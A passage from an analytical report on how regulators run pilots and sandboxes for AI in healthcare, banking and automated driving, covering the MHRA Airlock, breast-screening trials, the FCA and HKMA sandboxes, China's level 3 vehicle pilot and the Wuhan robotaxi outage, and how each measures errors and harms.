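A firm in that position can, without being dishonest, choose what its product competes against, what counts as an error and which cases to leave out. AutoMedica could have compared SmartGuideline with another product that searches guidelines, which would have been a closer contest than the one with a general chatbot, and Panakeia could have counted patients. An outside evaluator with the same data might well have made different choices, but the published accounts don't include enough information for outsiders to redo the analysis.

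MHRA's defence is that it isn't judging the products. Its *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) explains that the Airlock is "not a route to market", so MHRA can learn about products without affecting patients' care. When MHRA announced the first firms, it also said that selection was not regulatory approval. It describes the second round's case studies as illustrations of how manufacturers approach these problems.

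The defence is a good one for that purpose, because even a test that makes a product look better than it is can reveal that nobody knows when an update needs a new approval, or that British law has no standard for an AI that finds more than the experts do. The firms were probably also more candid because no licence was at stake. TORTUS publicised that one of its safeguards made no measurable difference, though it had little reason to.

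The results are a much weaker reason to buy any of the products. MHRA did not count the errors itself, although a hospital manager who reads in a brochure that a product made none in a test with the national regulator will probably assume that it did. MHRA hired an outside evaluator, the research agency Woodnewton, to assess the programme rather than the products. Woodnewton interviewed and surveyed participants and observed meetings. Participants valued the open discussion, but their most consistent complaint was that it had not yet led to clear guidance. The Airlock's technical experts thought that testing needed 6 to 12 months, but the firms had about five.

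Who does the testing will soon matter more. In October 2026 MHRA opened a third round, on how to monitor products after hospitals start using them. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) says the government will also explore staged authorisation, which would let the health service use promising tools earlier, under close supervision, while evidence accumulates. Those would be full pilots, in which patients could be harmed. In November the agency announced a separate sandbox for mental health in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026).

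### Moscow's entrance exam

Moscow's health authorities test the products themselves. Since 2020 the city has run an experiment in which software from competing firms reads X-rays, CT scans and mammograms from its hospitals and clinics. A firm must first show that its software can process the city's files. City specialists then run the software on scans with known answers and admit it only if it separates diseased from healthy patients well enough.

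Medical pilots have used a threshold of 0.81 on a measure called AUC, which is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen scan with the disease higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1.

Admitted software analyzes new scans. Radiologists see its results but remain responsible for the diagnosis. The specialists keep checking samples of the software's output for technical faults, such as a missing result, and for medical mistakes. If a product falls below the limits, the city suspends it until the firm corrects it.

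This design addresses several weaknesses of the Airlock. The same examiner tests competing products, firms do not assess their own software, and a bad result has consequences. But the threshold is modest. Given pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan, software scoring 0.81 would rank nearly one in five pairs in the wrong order. The city's specialists are independent of the firms but not of the project, because the city wants the technology to succeed. Because the experiment did not randomly assign patients to care with or without AI, the city can find out which products read scans badly but not whether patients are better off.

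### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Swedish researchers tested that directly by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

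Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). Screening with AI found 338 of the 420 cancers that came to light before the next round, a sensitivity of 80.5 percent, compared with 262 of 355, or 73.8 percent, without AI. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so AI helped find more cancers without noticeably more false alarms.

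The remaining cancers, 82 with AI and 93 without, appeared between two screenings. Researchers pay particular attention to these "interval cancers" because they include tumours that the radiologists missed and ones that grew fast. The AI group had 12 percent fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did.

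The two groups were almost the same size, so their raw numbers can be compared directly. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening round. Some of the other 65 may be tumours that ordinary screening would have caught two years later, when treatment might have been harder. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish these explanations, because if AI merely found cancers earlier, the next round should find fewer in that group.

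Germany's PRAIM study was larger and closer to everyday practice, but its researchers did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covers about 460,000 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and called back about the same share of women in both groups. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software rated as highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature prompted the radiologist to look again. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

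The radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram. If they used it more often for worrying images, it would appear to find more cancers than it really did. The researchers adjusted for known differences of this kind, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Employees of Vara, which makes the software, co-wrote the paper. The result is more convincing because the Swedish trial, which used different software and random assignment, found an effect in the same direction.

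In February 2025 the British government announced EDITH, a trial on a similar scale, with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. It is meant to test whether one specialist with AI can do the work of the usual two.

### Utah's first results

In all of these studies, a professional still makes the final decision. Utah's agreement with Doctronic gives the software more independence, because doctors check its prescription renewals in advance only until it passes the first phase.

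Fierce Healthcare reported that the software agreed with the reviewing physicians 91 percent of the time, which is still the main published result. At that rate, a physician would have objected to about 90 of every 1,000 renewals sent straight to pharmacies in the second phase, though Utah can reasonably expect the software to improve before then.

The rate covers only cases where the software recommends a renewal too readily, which may expose a patient to a drug interaction. It leaves out cases where the software is too cautious and sends people back to a doctor they may not be able to see before their tablets run out. To measure those, physicians would also have to review the requests that the software turned down or passed on to a doctor.

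Critics have focused on the law and on how Utah made the agreement. It is still not known whether patients do better. The case for the pilot depends on patients taking their medicines more regularly, which doctors' agreement with the software does not show.

### Accuracy, patients' health and workload

The evidence is strongest on accuracy, but only for particular tasks. The Swedish trial shows that one AI product helped experienced radiologists in a well-organised screening service to find more cancers. The Airlock's figures show that some products did well on cases their makers had chosen. A hospital could not predict from either result how a different product would do on its own patients, which is the reason for an entrance exam like Moscow's.

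There is much less evidence about patients' health. Interval cancers are the closest any of these programmes comes to a health outcome, and the difference in those could be due to chance. Nobody has yet shown that AI in screening prevents deaths from breast cancer. Showing this would take many more years of follow-up, and by then hospitals will be using different software.

The evidence on workload also comes mainly from Sweden. In the trial's interim results, radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without, a reduction of 44 percent. The total saving is probably smaller, because each additional cancer detected leads to further scans, a biopsy and treatment. Panakeia's software could let a laboratory skip up to four in five of its separate tests, but the company did not measure the effect on the laboratory's workload. In the first phase of Utah's pilot, the software saves the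 reviewing physicians little work, because they have to look at every renewal.

TORTUS sells its software as a way to reduce doctors' paperwork, but its Airlock study measured errors, not time saved. Checking every line of a draft may use up most of the time the software saves, and doctors who save a lot of time may be skipping the checks. Firms should therefore measure time and missed errors in the same consultations. The Swedish researchers came closest to doing this. They removed the second radiologist from most readings during the trial, so their cancer figures include any harm from using fewer radiologists.

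## What have financial pilots found?

Banks that test AI have published many figures on time saved and very few on errors. The fullest public accounts come from Britain and Hong Kong, where regulators choose and advise the firms but leave most of the measuring to them.

### Britain's two programmes

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, runs one AI programme for early experiments and another for products that are nearly ready. The first, the Supercharged Sandbox, gives firms powerful processors, software tools, mentors and synthetic data (invented records that resemble real ones). Firms work in a closed cloud environment with no customers, so this programme isn't a pilot in the strict sense.

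The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* lists two cohorts. The first ran from September 2025 to January 2026, with 22 firms chosen from 132 applicants. They worked on financial guidance, support for vulnerable customers, wider access to services and crime detection. The second has 21 organisations chosen from 199 applicants and ends on 31 December 2026. Its projects include payments made by AI agents, fraud detection and tools for governing AI. The FCA accepted about one applicant in nine for the second cohort, compared with more than a third in the first four rounds of its older, general Regulatory Sandbox, according to the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026).

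Developers can use synthetic data to run a fraud detector on thousands of frauds without putting anyone's account at risk, but the people who make the data decide what fraud looks like in it. If the simulated criminals always send the money abroad within an hour, a detector that catches all of them may still miss a real criminal who waits three days.

In AI Live Testing, the second programme, firms test their AI products with real customers. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* describes three phases. First, the firm and the FCA discuss what the system does and what could go wrong. The FCA and Advai, a British company that specialises in testing AI, then examine the firm's plans for tests, safeguards and monitoring. Finally, the firm runs the system in the market and assesses the findings with the FCA. The FCA does not audit or certify the AI, but it can give a firm individual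 guidance, waive or modify a rule, or end the firm's participation at any time.

The FCA has a larger role in the joint assessment than Britain's medicines regulator has in the AI Airlock, where firms analyse their own results. But the FCA still relies on data the firm collects. If a bank records complaints but not wrongly blocked payments, the assessment will miss those payments.

Seven firms joined the first cohort, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Eight more began testing in April 2026. According to Retail Banker International (2026), they are Barclays, Lloyds, UBS, Experian, Aereve, Coadjute, GoCardless and Palindrome, and their uses include investment guidance, credit score information, payments by AI agents and money-laundering checks.

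Outsiders cannot yet tell how well these systems worked. In January 2026 the FCA expected to publish its evaluation by the end of the year, but the FCA (2026) later postponed publication to the first quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, it has published advice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), released in October, collects examples of good and poor practice from both programmes and from ordinary supervision. In November the FCA (2026) added a platform with real examples of AI in use. This material can help a bank design better controls, but the bank would need error rates to decide whether to buy a product.

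The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses received before the tests began, 15 of them from regulated firms. Respondents asked whether 90 percent accuracy is enough or a model should reach 95 percent, and whether it has to beat the humans it replaces or only match them. They also complained that suppliers may refuse to disclose a model's known biases or margins of error, and may update it without the bank noticing. The evaluation will be most useful if it answers these questions for particular products.

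The FCA also wants Live Testing to get products to market. One of its officials spoke of helping firms escape "perpetual pilots" (QA Financial, 2026). This is sensible when a good product is held up by uncertainty about the rules. But if officials count launches as successes, they have little reason to welcome a finding that a product should stay off the market.

Demand for the regulator's help with AI is growing. In November 2026 the FCA (2026) reported that AI was involved in 37 percent of applications to its Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, a service that explains the rules to new firms, up from 31 percent in 2025. Both services are separate from the FCA's two AI programmes. AI is already more widely used than these figures suggest. BCLP, a law firm, cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 75 percent of firms already used it. Live Testing has admitted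 15 firms, so most financial AI in Britain has reached customers without going through such a pilot.

### Hong Kong's banks

In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, announced a sandbox for generative AI, which produces text, images or video. Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, supplies the computing power. In 2026, the HKMA and the city's securities, insurance and pension regulators expanded the scheme and named it the GenA.I. Sandbox++.

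| Cohort | Announced | Proposals | Uses chosen | Institutions | Technology partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2024 | over 40 | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Second | October 2025 | over 60 | 27 | 20 | 14 |
| First of the Sandbox++ | August 2026 | nearly 100 | 36 | 30 | 27 |

The newest cohort focuses on AI agents. The HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* lists customer onboarding, payments and insurance claims as processes for agents to handle from start to finish. Some firms will also test whether one AI can supervise the actions of another. The regulators ranked proposals by innovation, technical complexity and value to the industry, with advice from a committee of academics. They scheduled the technical trials to start in late 2026, so there are no results yet.

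In the HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), banks in the first cohort reported cutting the time to prepare suspicious transaction reports and case narratives by 30 to 80 percent. (A bank files such a report when it suspects money laundering.) The time to process a memo fell from a day to about five minutes. Users rated 86 percent of outputs favourably, and over 70 percent of the AI's credit assessments as valuable references.

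The banks supplied all these figures, and the HKMA did not report how many documents or users they were based on, or how many of the faster reports contained mistakes. User ratings are also a weak check on accuracy, because a busy loan officer may like a fluent credit assessment with a wrong revenue figure as much as a correct one. The HKMA nevertheless concluded that the sandbox had "conclusively demonstrated" the technology's potential to redefine banking. The figures support only the narrower claim that staff at some banks produced drafts faster and mostly liked them.

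One bank's anti-money-laundering project shows how a good score can mislead. The bank trained a language model on 1,000 sample narratives and scored its drafts with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure from 0 to 1 how much of a text's wording matches a human-written version, not whether its facts are right. The scores rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86, and the HKMA called the model a viable tool for helping investigators.

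A 200-word draft that gives the suspicious transfer as HK$500,000 instead of HK$50,000 still shares 199 words with the correct report, so it will score very well. An investigator would learn more from a count of wrong names, dates and amounts. The scores are also suspiciously high for free writing, since two people who describe the same case rarely choose nearly the same words. Perhaps the reports follow a strict template, or the test cases closely resembled the training cases.

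Another bank trained a small model to find investment opportunities in the news. A larger language model compared successive versions on 500 articles and chose the last version in about 70 percent of cases. The bank also counted how often each version agreed with a large model's analysis. Neither figure measures whether the investments would have made money.

### Controls against false and biased answers

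The Hong Kong banks tried several ways to stop chatbots from making things up. The simplest was to instruct the model to answer only from a supplied text, and to refer the customer to a human if the answer wasn't there. Some had the model cite the paragraph it relied on, so that a customer or employee could check it. One bank made the model's choice of each next word less random. Another found that its model made mistakes with product names, so it had the model write a placeholder, which was then replaced with the real name from a database.

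These controls are sensible, and the HKMA acknowledges that instructions alone are "a mitigation, not a guarantee". But its chapter on false answers does not report how often the chatbots invented something with and without each control, a comparison TORTUS published for its medical notes. Without those figures for the chatbots, a bank that copies all the Hong Kong controls may spend money on some that do nothing.

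For small-business loans, one bank had its model write out its reasoning in steps, such as comparing the applicant's revenue with the required minimum. A loan officer can check each figure against the file. But the steps a language model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer, so a clear explanation is poor evidence that nothing else influenced the decision.

A bank also tested its chatbot for bias. Staff wrote pairs of questions that were identical except for one detail, such as the customer's age or sex, and hid that detail in the answers before comparing them. They assessed more than 500 results for similarity, clarity and tone. This is a good way to test a chatbot because any consistent difference in the answers must come from the detail that changed.

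The remedies were less convincing. One is a filter that rewrites a customer's question before it reaches the model. In the HKMA's example, a question about an "elderly retiree" becomes one about a person "with a low-risk tolerance and fixed income". The rewrite is meant to prevent assumptions based on age, but it assumes that an elderly retiree avoids risk and lives on a fixed income. A wealthy 75-year-old who is happy to take risks would get unsuitable advice.

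### China's public notices

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, makes firms tell the public about a project before it starts. It launched its fintech innovation regulatory tool in Beijing in December 2019 and later extended it to other cities. One of the first six projects, from ICBC, used connected sensors to trace goods and support lending along a supply chain.

Each applicant publishes a declaration that describes the service, the technology, the data it uses, the legal basis and the risks. The declaration must also explain how customers can complain, how the firm will compensate them if they lose money, and how it will withdraw the service without stranding them. Compensation can come from money set aside in advance or from insurance. Once the declaration is published, the public usually has about a week to comment.

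The EU's AI Act does not require insurance, and the compensation rule fills that gap. The exit plan makes it easier for the regulator to stop a test.

A week is a short time to find and read a technical notice, though, and most customers probably never see one. The tool also makes firms disclose much more at the start of a test than at the end. Notices of completed projects tend to describe the benefits and leave out losses and error rates. Compensation works only for people who know they have lost something. Customers can see that money has left their account, but an applicant whom a model wrongly refuses a loan usually can't tell that the refusal was a mistake.

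### A credit model on trial for six months

Suppose a lender tries a new model on 10,000 applicants for three-year loans. If the lender approved them all, 9,000 would repay and 1,000 would default. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which default at the same rate. The model decides as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 6,480 | 1,350 | 7,830 |
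| Would repay, refused | 720 | 450 | 1,170 |
| Would default, approved | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Would default, refused | 480 | 120 | 600 |

The model is right in 84 percent of cases. A lender that approved everybody would be right in 90 percent, but would probably lose more money, because one default can wipe out the profit on several good loans. The FCA therefore could not have given a general answer to the respondents who asked whether 90 or 95 percent was enough, because the answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs and who pays for it.

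The lender would see almost none of this in a six-month pilot. Suppose it makes loans at a steady rate and counts a default after three missed monthly payments, and the 400 defaults are spread evenly over the rest of the three years. When the pilot ends, the average loan is three months old and only about 9 of the 400 defaults have appeared. A worse model that let through 500 defaults would have produced about 11 by then, and chance could easily explain a difference of two.

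Some signs of unequal treatment appear sooner. If the lender knows who belongs to which group, it can see at once that the model approves 85 percent of group A and 71.5 percent of group B. It can't yet tell whether the gap reflects a real difference in risk. In this example it doesn't, and the model refuses a quarter of the good borrowers in group B compared with a tenth in group A. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* reports that firms also struggle to decide how large a gap is acceptable. The Hong Kong method of paired questions might miss the gap, because a model that isn't given a person's group can still treat the groups differently through postcodes or job titles.

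The hardest errors to find are the model's refusals of 1,170 good borrowers. The lender never gives them a loan, so even after three years it can't see that they would have repaid. If half of them borrow elsewhere and each pays £600 more in interest, they lose £351,000 in total, which doesn't appear in the lender's accounts.

A lender could approve a random sample of the applicants its model refuses to find those who would repay. Of 100 such loans, borrowers would repay about 66 and default on 34. The defaults would cost the lender money and leave some borrowers with debts they couldn't afford. Checking credit records to see whether refused applicants repaid other lenders is cheaper and safer, but it leaves out anyone whom every lender turned down.

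Fraud detection suits a short pilot much better than credit or investment guidance does. Customers tend to report stolen money within days or weeks, and they call the bank when it blocks a genuine payment. The FCA expects each Live Testing cohort to run for about six months and wants every test finished in time for its evaluation. Six months could be long enough for a payments product. For credit or investment guidance, the FCA would need to ask firms for outcomes again in two or three years, after the programme's report has come out.

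### Who benefits from sandboxes?

Most research on financial sandboxes has examined whether they help firms. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Giulio Cornelli and co-authors, studied the FCA's original sandbox. Firms that entered raised about 15 percent more capital afterwards, relative to firms that did not enter, and their probability of raising any capital rose by half. The paper attributes this partly to investors learning more about the firms and partly to lower regulatory costs and uncertainty.

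This is better evidence than a count of successful graduates because it compares firms before and after entry with others over the same period. But it can't fully rule out that the FCA picked firms that were about to do well anyway. Investors may also fund a lender because its model is profitable, even if the model treats some customers badly.

The FCA's own preliminary research found that about 71 percent of the firms that had been through the Regulatory Sandbox were still active in September 2026. This figure is hard to compare with the five-year survival rate for new British businesses, which is about two in five, because the sandbox firms include recent entrants and the FCA selected all of them. The FCA is still studying whether the firms continue to offer the products they tested.

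Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of harm to customers. Such a study would compare complaints, refunds and losses per thousand customers at sandbox firms with those at firms of similar age that sell similar products. Some of the data already exists, because British firms report complaints to the FCA and the Financial Ombudsman Service publishes its decisions on disputes. Complaints would show problems such as blocked accounts, unexplained charges and bad advice, but would not identify borrowers who were wrongly refused.

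Sandbox customers may fare better than others, because someone at the regulator has looked at the product. A government that uses the capital figures to argue for more sandboxes is assuming that customers fare better, without having checked.

### When many firms react alike

Even a perfect study of individual firms would miss harm that arises from their combined actions. Suppose a fund's model sells £100 million of shares whenever the market falls by 2 percent, and every £1 billion of sales pushes prices down by another 1 percent. In a pilot with one fund, the sale lowers prices by a further 0.1 percent, which is too small to notice. If 30 funds use the same model, they sell £3 billion together and prices fall by another 3 percent, which may be enough to trigger a second round of selling. Each of the 30 funds could still pass its own test, because each test holds the rest of the market fixed.

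This can happen even when firms use different products, because models trained on the same data, or built on the same language model, may learn to respond to the same signals. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned in April 2025 that shared weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risk at once. A shared supplier can also fail. If ten banks rely on one company's model to check payments and the model goes down, all ten must either stop payments or let them through unchecked.

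*FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported in October that the FCA had warned about the second danger. But the Supercharged Sandbox may add slightly to the problem, since it gives every firm in the second cohort access to Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The firms are not committed to Claude and can switch to another supplier later, but a start-up that has spent six months fitting its product to one model will find it easiest to keep that model.

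The British Treasury can place suppliers that the financial system depends on under direct oversight, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard noted in a 2026 overview that the Treasury had not yet designated any. The overview cites a January 2026 report in which Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that regulators were not doing enough about AI. The committee called for AI-specific stress tests, in which firms work through an imagined crisis to see whether they would cope. In July the Mills Review, carried out for the FCA, recommended stronger "system-wide coordination and oversight", according to JURIST's *UK financial regulator publishes landmark AI review*.

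Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, argued in September 2026 that people need to understand and control powerful AI systems before regulating them (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). There is a good case for testing first, because if officials write rules before they know how models fail, the rules may guard against the wrong failures. But no single firm can test the whole financial system, and firms may be reluctant to hand over their trading models, so somebody needs the authority to make them take part.

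The Bank already has a method it could adapt for AI. In 2023 and 2024 it presented about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms with the same imaginary market shock and asked what each would buy and sell. It then worked out how those trades would affect one another and shared the results with the firms for a second round. To test AI, the Bank could ask firms to run the scenario through their actual models instead of describing what they expect to do. This would at least show whether 30 models would sell at the same time in the scenario, though they may behave differently in a real panic.

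Hong Kong could try something similar with AI agents. The 36 uses in its new cohort will share a platform at Cyberport, and several involve payments or claims. Its regulators have announced tests in which one AI supervises another. They could also let different firms' agents deal with each other on the platform, for example by having a thousand simulated customers all tell their agents to move their savings to whichever bank pays the most interest.

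## What have transport pilots found?

The safety data on automated cars is much better than the data on AI in banking, but most of it comes from one American company, Waymo. China has a national pilot that proceeds in careful stages and several large robotaxi fleets, but its officials and companies have published very little about crashes.

The rules for these vehicles depend on how much of the driving they do, which engineers rank from 0 to 5. At level 2, which many new cars offer, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. At level 4, which includes robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, the car needs no human within set conditions, such as one mapped part of a city.

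### Two cars from 29 bids

In November 2023 four Chinese ministries invited bids for a national pilot of level 3 and level 4 vehicles. The application form needed stamps from the carmaker, the organisation that would operate the cars and the city government. This gives the city a stake in the result, since it has to provide suitable roads and its police deal with any crashes.

The ministries received 29 bids and chose nine in June 2024. The winning carmakers included BYD, NIO and several state-owned manufacturers, and the trials were to take place in seven cities, according to CGTN's *China approves first public trials of advanced autonomous driving* (2024). *China approves nine automakers for L3 intelligent connected vehicle pilot program* (Gabriella, 2024) notes that the chosen carmakers could not yet drive on public roads.

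Each car first had to pass tests in simulation, on a closed track and then on real roads. Under the ministries' guide to the pilot, the carmaker must check its simulations against the track and road results, and may not change the driving software or hardware during the tests. Huanqiu's *What Do the First Level 3 Approvals Mean?* (2025) reports that outside testing organisations and experts examined the cars, and that officials checked whether the host city could handle an emergency. These checks are more independent than the testing in Britain's AI Airlock. But the guide contains no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how many dangerous situations a car could mishandle and still be approved.

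Two cars had passed by December 2025. A Changan saloon may drive itself only in traffic jams on certain expressways in Chongqing, in a single lane at up to 50 km/h. A saloon from Arcfox, a brand of the state-owned group BAIC, may drive itself in a single lane at up to 80 km/h on three expressways in Beijing. Private buyers can't get either car with the system switched on, but people can hail one for a ride. Liu Fawang, an official at the industry ministry's equipment centre, told China Daily (2026) that the principle was to start with "small, specific applications".

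Beijing issued its first level 3 number plates to three cars, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025). If each drove 200 kilometres a day, the three would cover about 136,000 miles in a year. American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would have about 0.3 crashes over the same distance, so a year without a crash would be almost no evidence that the cars are safe.

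In October 2026 an industry ministry official said a second batch was under way, according to China National Radio's *Level 3 Access Pilot Expands* (2026). He said test vehicles of all kinds had driven more than 220 million kilometres in China, up from the 88 million that CGTN reported for April 2024. He gave no crash figures for the two approved models or the test vehicles.

### The part of level 3 that the pilot skips

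Level 3 appeals to drivers because they can read or answer messages in a traffic jam. The main danger comes when the car hands back control. At 80 km/h it travels 222 metres in the ten seconds a driver might need to look up, understand the situation and steer.

The Chinese pilot barely tests this. The ministries' guide requires a trained safety officer to sit in the driver's seat and watch the road whenever the system is on. The officer must have driven for at least three years and have no record of drink-driving. Someone watching the road will take over much faster than a commuter writing an email. It makes sense to test the software this way first, but the ministries would need another trial, with ordinary drivers, before private owners use it.

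In March 2025, a Xiaomi car in assisted driving mode (level 2) warned its driver of an obstacle only a few seconds before hitting a concrete barrier, according to the company. Three people died. China's government has since written its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that cars will have to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, and that manufacturers must ensure their systems are as safe as human drivers.

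The pilot's guide is much stronger on what happens after a crash. The operator must insure each car for at least 5 million yuan, about $700,000. The companies must upload video within two hours of a crash, and the footage must normally start at least 15 seconds before the crash. They have three working days to send the police a report. A company that withholds this information without good reason is held responsible for the crash. The victim's claim goes first to the insurer and then to the operator, which can recover the money from the carmaker if the carmaker was at fault.

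The guide also has a numerical stopping rule, which the EU's AI Act lacks. A model is removed from the pilot if its driving system is mostly to blame for a crash that kills one person or seriously injures three. After two lesser crashes for which the system is at least equally to blame, the police can ask the city to investigate. If the city finds a hazard, it suspends the system in every car with the same version. The crash reports go only to officials, and the guide doesn't require anyone to publish them.

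### City permits and Qingdao's delivery vehicles

Robotaxis and delivery vehicles in China operate mostly under permits from individual cities. Shanghai's draft rules, for example, set out four stages: road testing, trial use, trial operation and commercial operation. Supervision depends on the stage, the level of automation and how risky the road is.

In Qingdao, in Shandong province, more than 1,100 driverless delivery vehicles were on the streets by June 2026. Neolix, one of the companies there, had started its pilot a year earlier. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that Neolix's vehicles carry up to a tonne, reach 45 km/h and have made more than 1.5 million deliveries. The company says they cut the cost of local delivery by about half.

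Delivery vehicles are a good place to start because they have no passengers and can drive slowly. But a vehicle carrying a tonne at 45 km/h can kill a pedestrian, and the article gives no figures for crashes, injuries or kilometres driven. Qingdao could compare the fleet's safety with that of human couriers on electric scooters if it recorded injuries per delivery for both.

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had driven more than 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel by mid-2026. That is over half of Waymo's distance, but Baidu doesn't appear to have published a comparison with human drivers, as Waymo has.

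### The evening the robotaxis stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, between 80 and 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the road in Wuhan, some of them on busy ring roads. The police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries. *Apollo Go's Hundred Days at a Standstill in Wuhan* (2026), a commentary carried by Phoenix Tech, attributed the failure to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud platform. Without that connection, the cars followed their "minimal risk" procedure and stopped where they were. Several drivers then rear-ended them.

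Some passengers had trouble getting help. According to the commentary, one waited nearly two hours on an elevated road because neither the emergency button nor the car's phone brought anyone. But another passenger reached customer service in seconds and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *Users Find Apollo Go Cars Available in Parts of Wuhan* (2026). Baidu had not disclosed the cause five months later, so a lost connection is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

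This failure is especially instructive because few of the usual pilot measurements would have predicted it. Suppose a cloud fault stops every car in a fleet once every two years. The number of stoppages per car is the same whether the fleet has ten cars or 1,000, but a city can tow ten cars in an hour, while 1,000 would block its ambulances all evening. If the fault occurred in a small pilot, people would remember it as a minor nuisance.

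Waymo had a milder version of this problem in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Its cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some first sent a request to remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that they piled up, and cars sat waiting in the road. A test of one car at one dark junction would have shown it getting through after a short delay.

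The Chinese government's response was unusually broad. In April it stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles and told cities with pilots to review them, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The freeze reportedly kept companies from enlarging their fleets or entering new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and the ministries did not immediately comment. If the report was right, the limit was sensible, because a fault shared by more cars does more damage.

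By July some cities were issuing permits again, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*, and one of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go was back in three of Wuhan's outer districts by early August. Wuhan's transport officials had promised in April to publish what they found, but in September FintecDaily could still find no account of the cause or the repairs. Other cities that host Apollo Go may have received a private explanation, but their residents have not been given one.

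The final draft of the new national standard addressed the suspected fault by requiring a car that loses its connection or its remote help to handle the situation with its own computers. A regulator can test this cheaply by cutting the connection to a few cars on a closed road and watching where they stop.

### California's three stages

California also approves automated cars in stages, and it publishes much more than China does. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. These are the main steps toward a paid driverless service.

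| Stage | Safety driver | Fares | Main data the state requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Yes | No | Crash reports within 10 days, miles and takeovers every year |
| Driverless testing | No | No | The same |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes, with the commission's permit | Trips, miles and service to passengers every quarter |

A company with a pilot permit from the commission can also give the public free rides during testing, and it then files quarterly data too. To move up a stage, the company has to convince officials that the car can obey traffic law and stop safely if something fails. It must also have $5 million in insurance or another financial guarantee.

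For years California set no minimum distance that a self-driving car had to cover before moving to the next stage of testing or deployment. In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring 50,000 miles per stage for ordinary cars. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 480,000 miles, so 50,000 miles can reveal a car that crashes ten or twenty times as often as they do, but not one that crashes twice as often. The minimum is still useful, but meeting it doesn't prove that a car is safe.

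### Why takeover counts mislead

The best-known figures from California's tests are counts of disengagements, when the software fails or the safety driver has to take over. Journalists used to rank companies by miles driven between disengagements, but disengagements are a poor measure of safety because each company decides which takeovers to report and where its cars drive.

Apple's reports from 2018 show how much the takeover rate depends on what counts as a takeover. Early in the year, Apple reported about one takeover per mile. From July it counted only "important" takeovers, and reported 28 in 56,135 miles, or about one every 2,000 miles.

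The number of takeovers also depends on the route. A company that tests on wide suburban roads at noon can have fewer takeovers than one that tests downtown at night, even with worse software. A company can also lower its count by telling safety drivers to wait a little longer before they intervene, which makes the test more dangerous. Once the car has no safety driver, there is nobody to take over, and requests for remote help don't count as takeovers.

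In their 2022 reports, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had about 96,000 miles per disengagement, and Waymo had about 17,000. Cruise did far better on this measure but lost its permits a year later.

Takeovers can still be useful if engineers simulate what would have happened without them. In 2020 Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles of driving in and around Phoenix. It reported 18 real collisions and contacts, and another 29 that would probably have happened if the safety driver had not stepped in. An evaluator learns much more from those 29 than from a count of every takeover, although the estimate depends on how accurate the simulation is.

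### What Cruise left out

Shortly before 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road against the lights. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty self-driving Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, with her body partly underneath. She survived with serious injuries. The driver of the first car fled.

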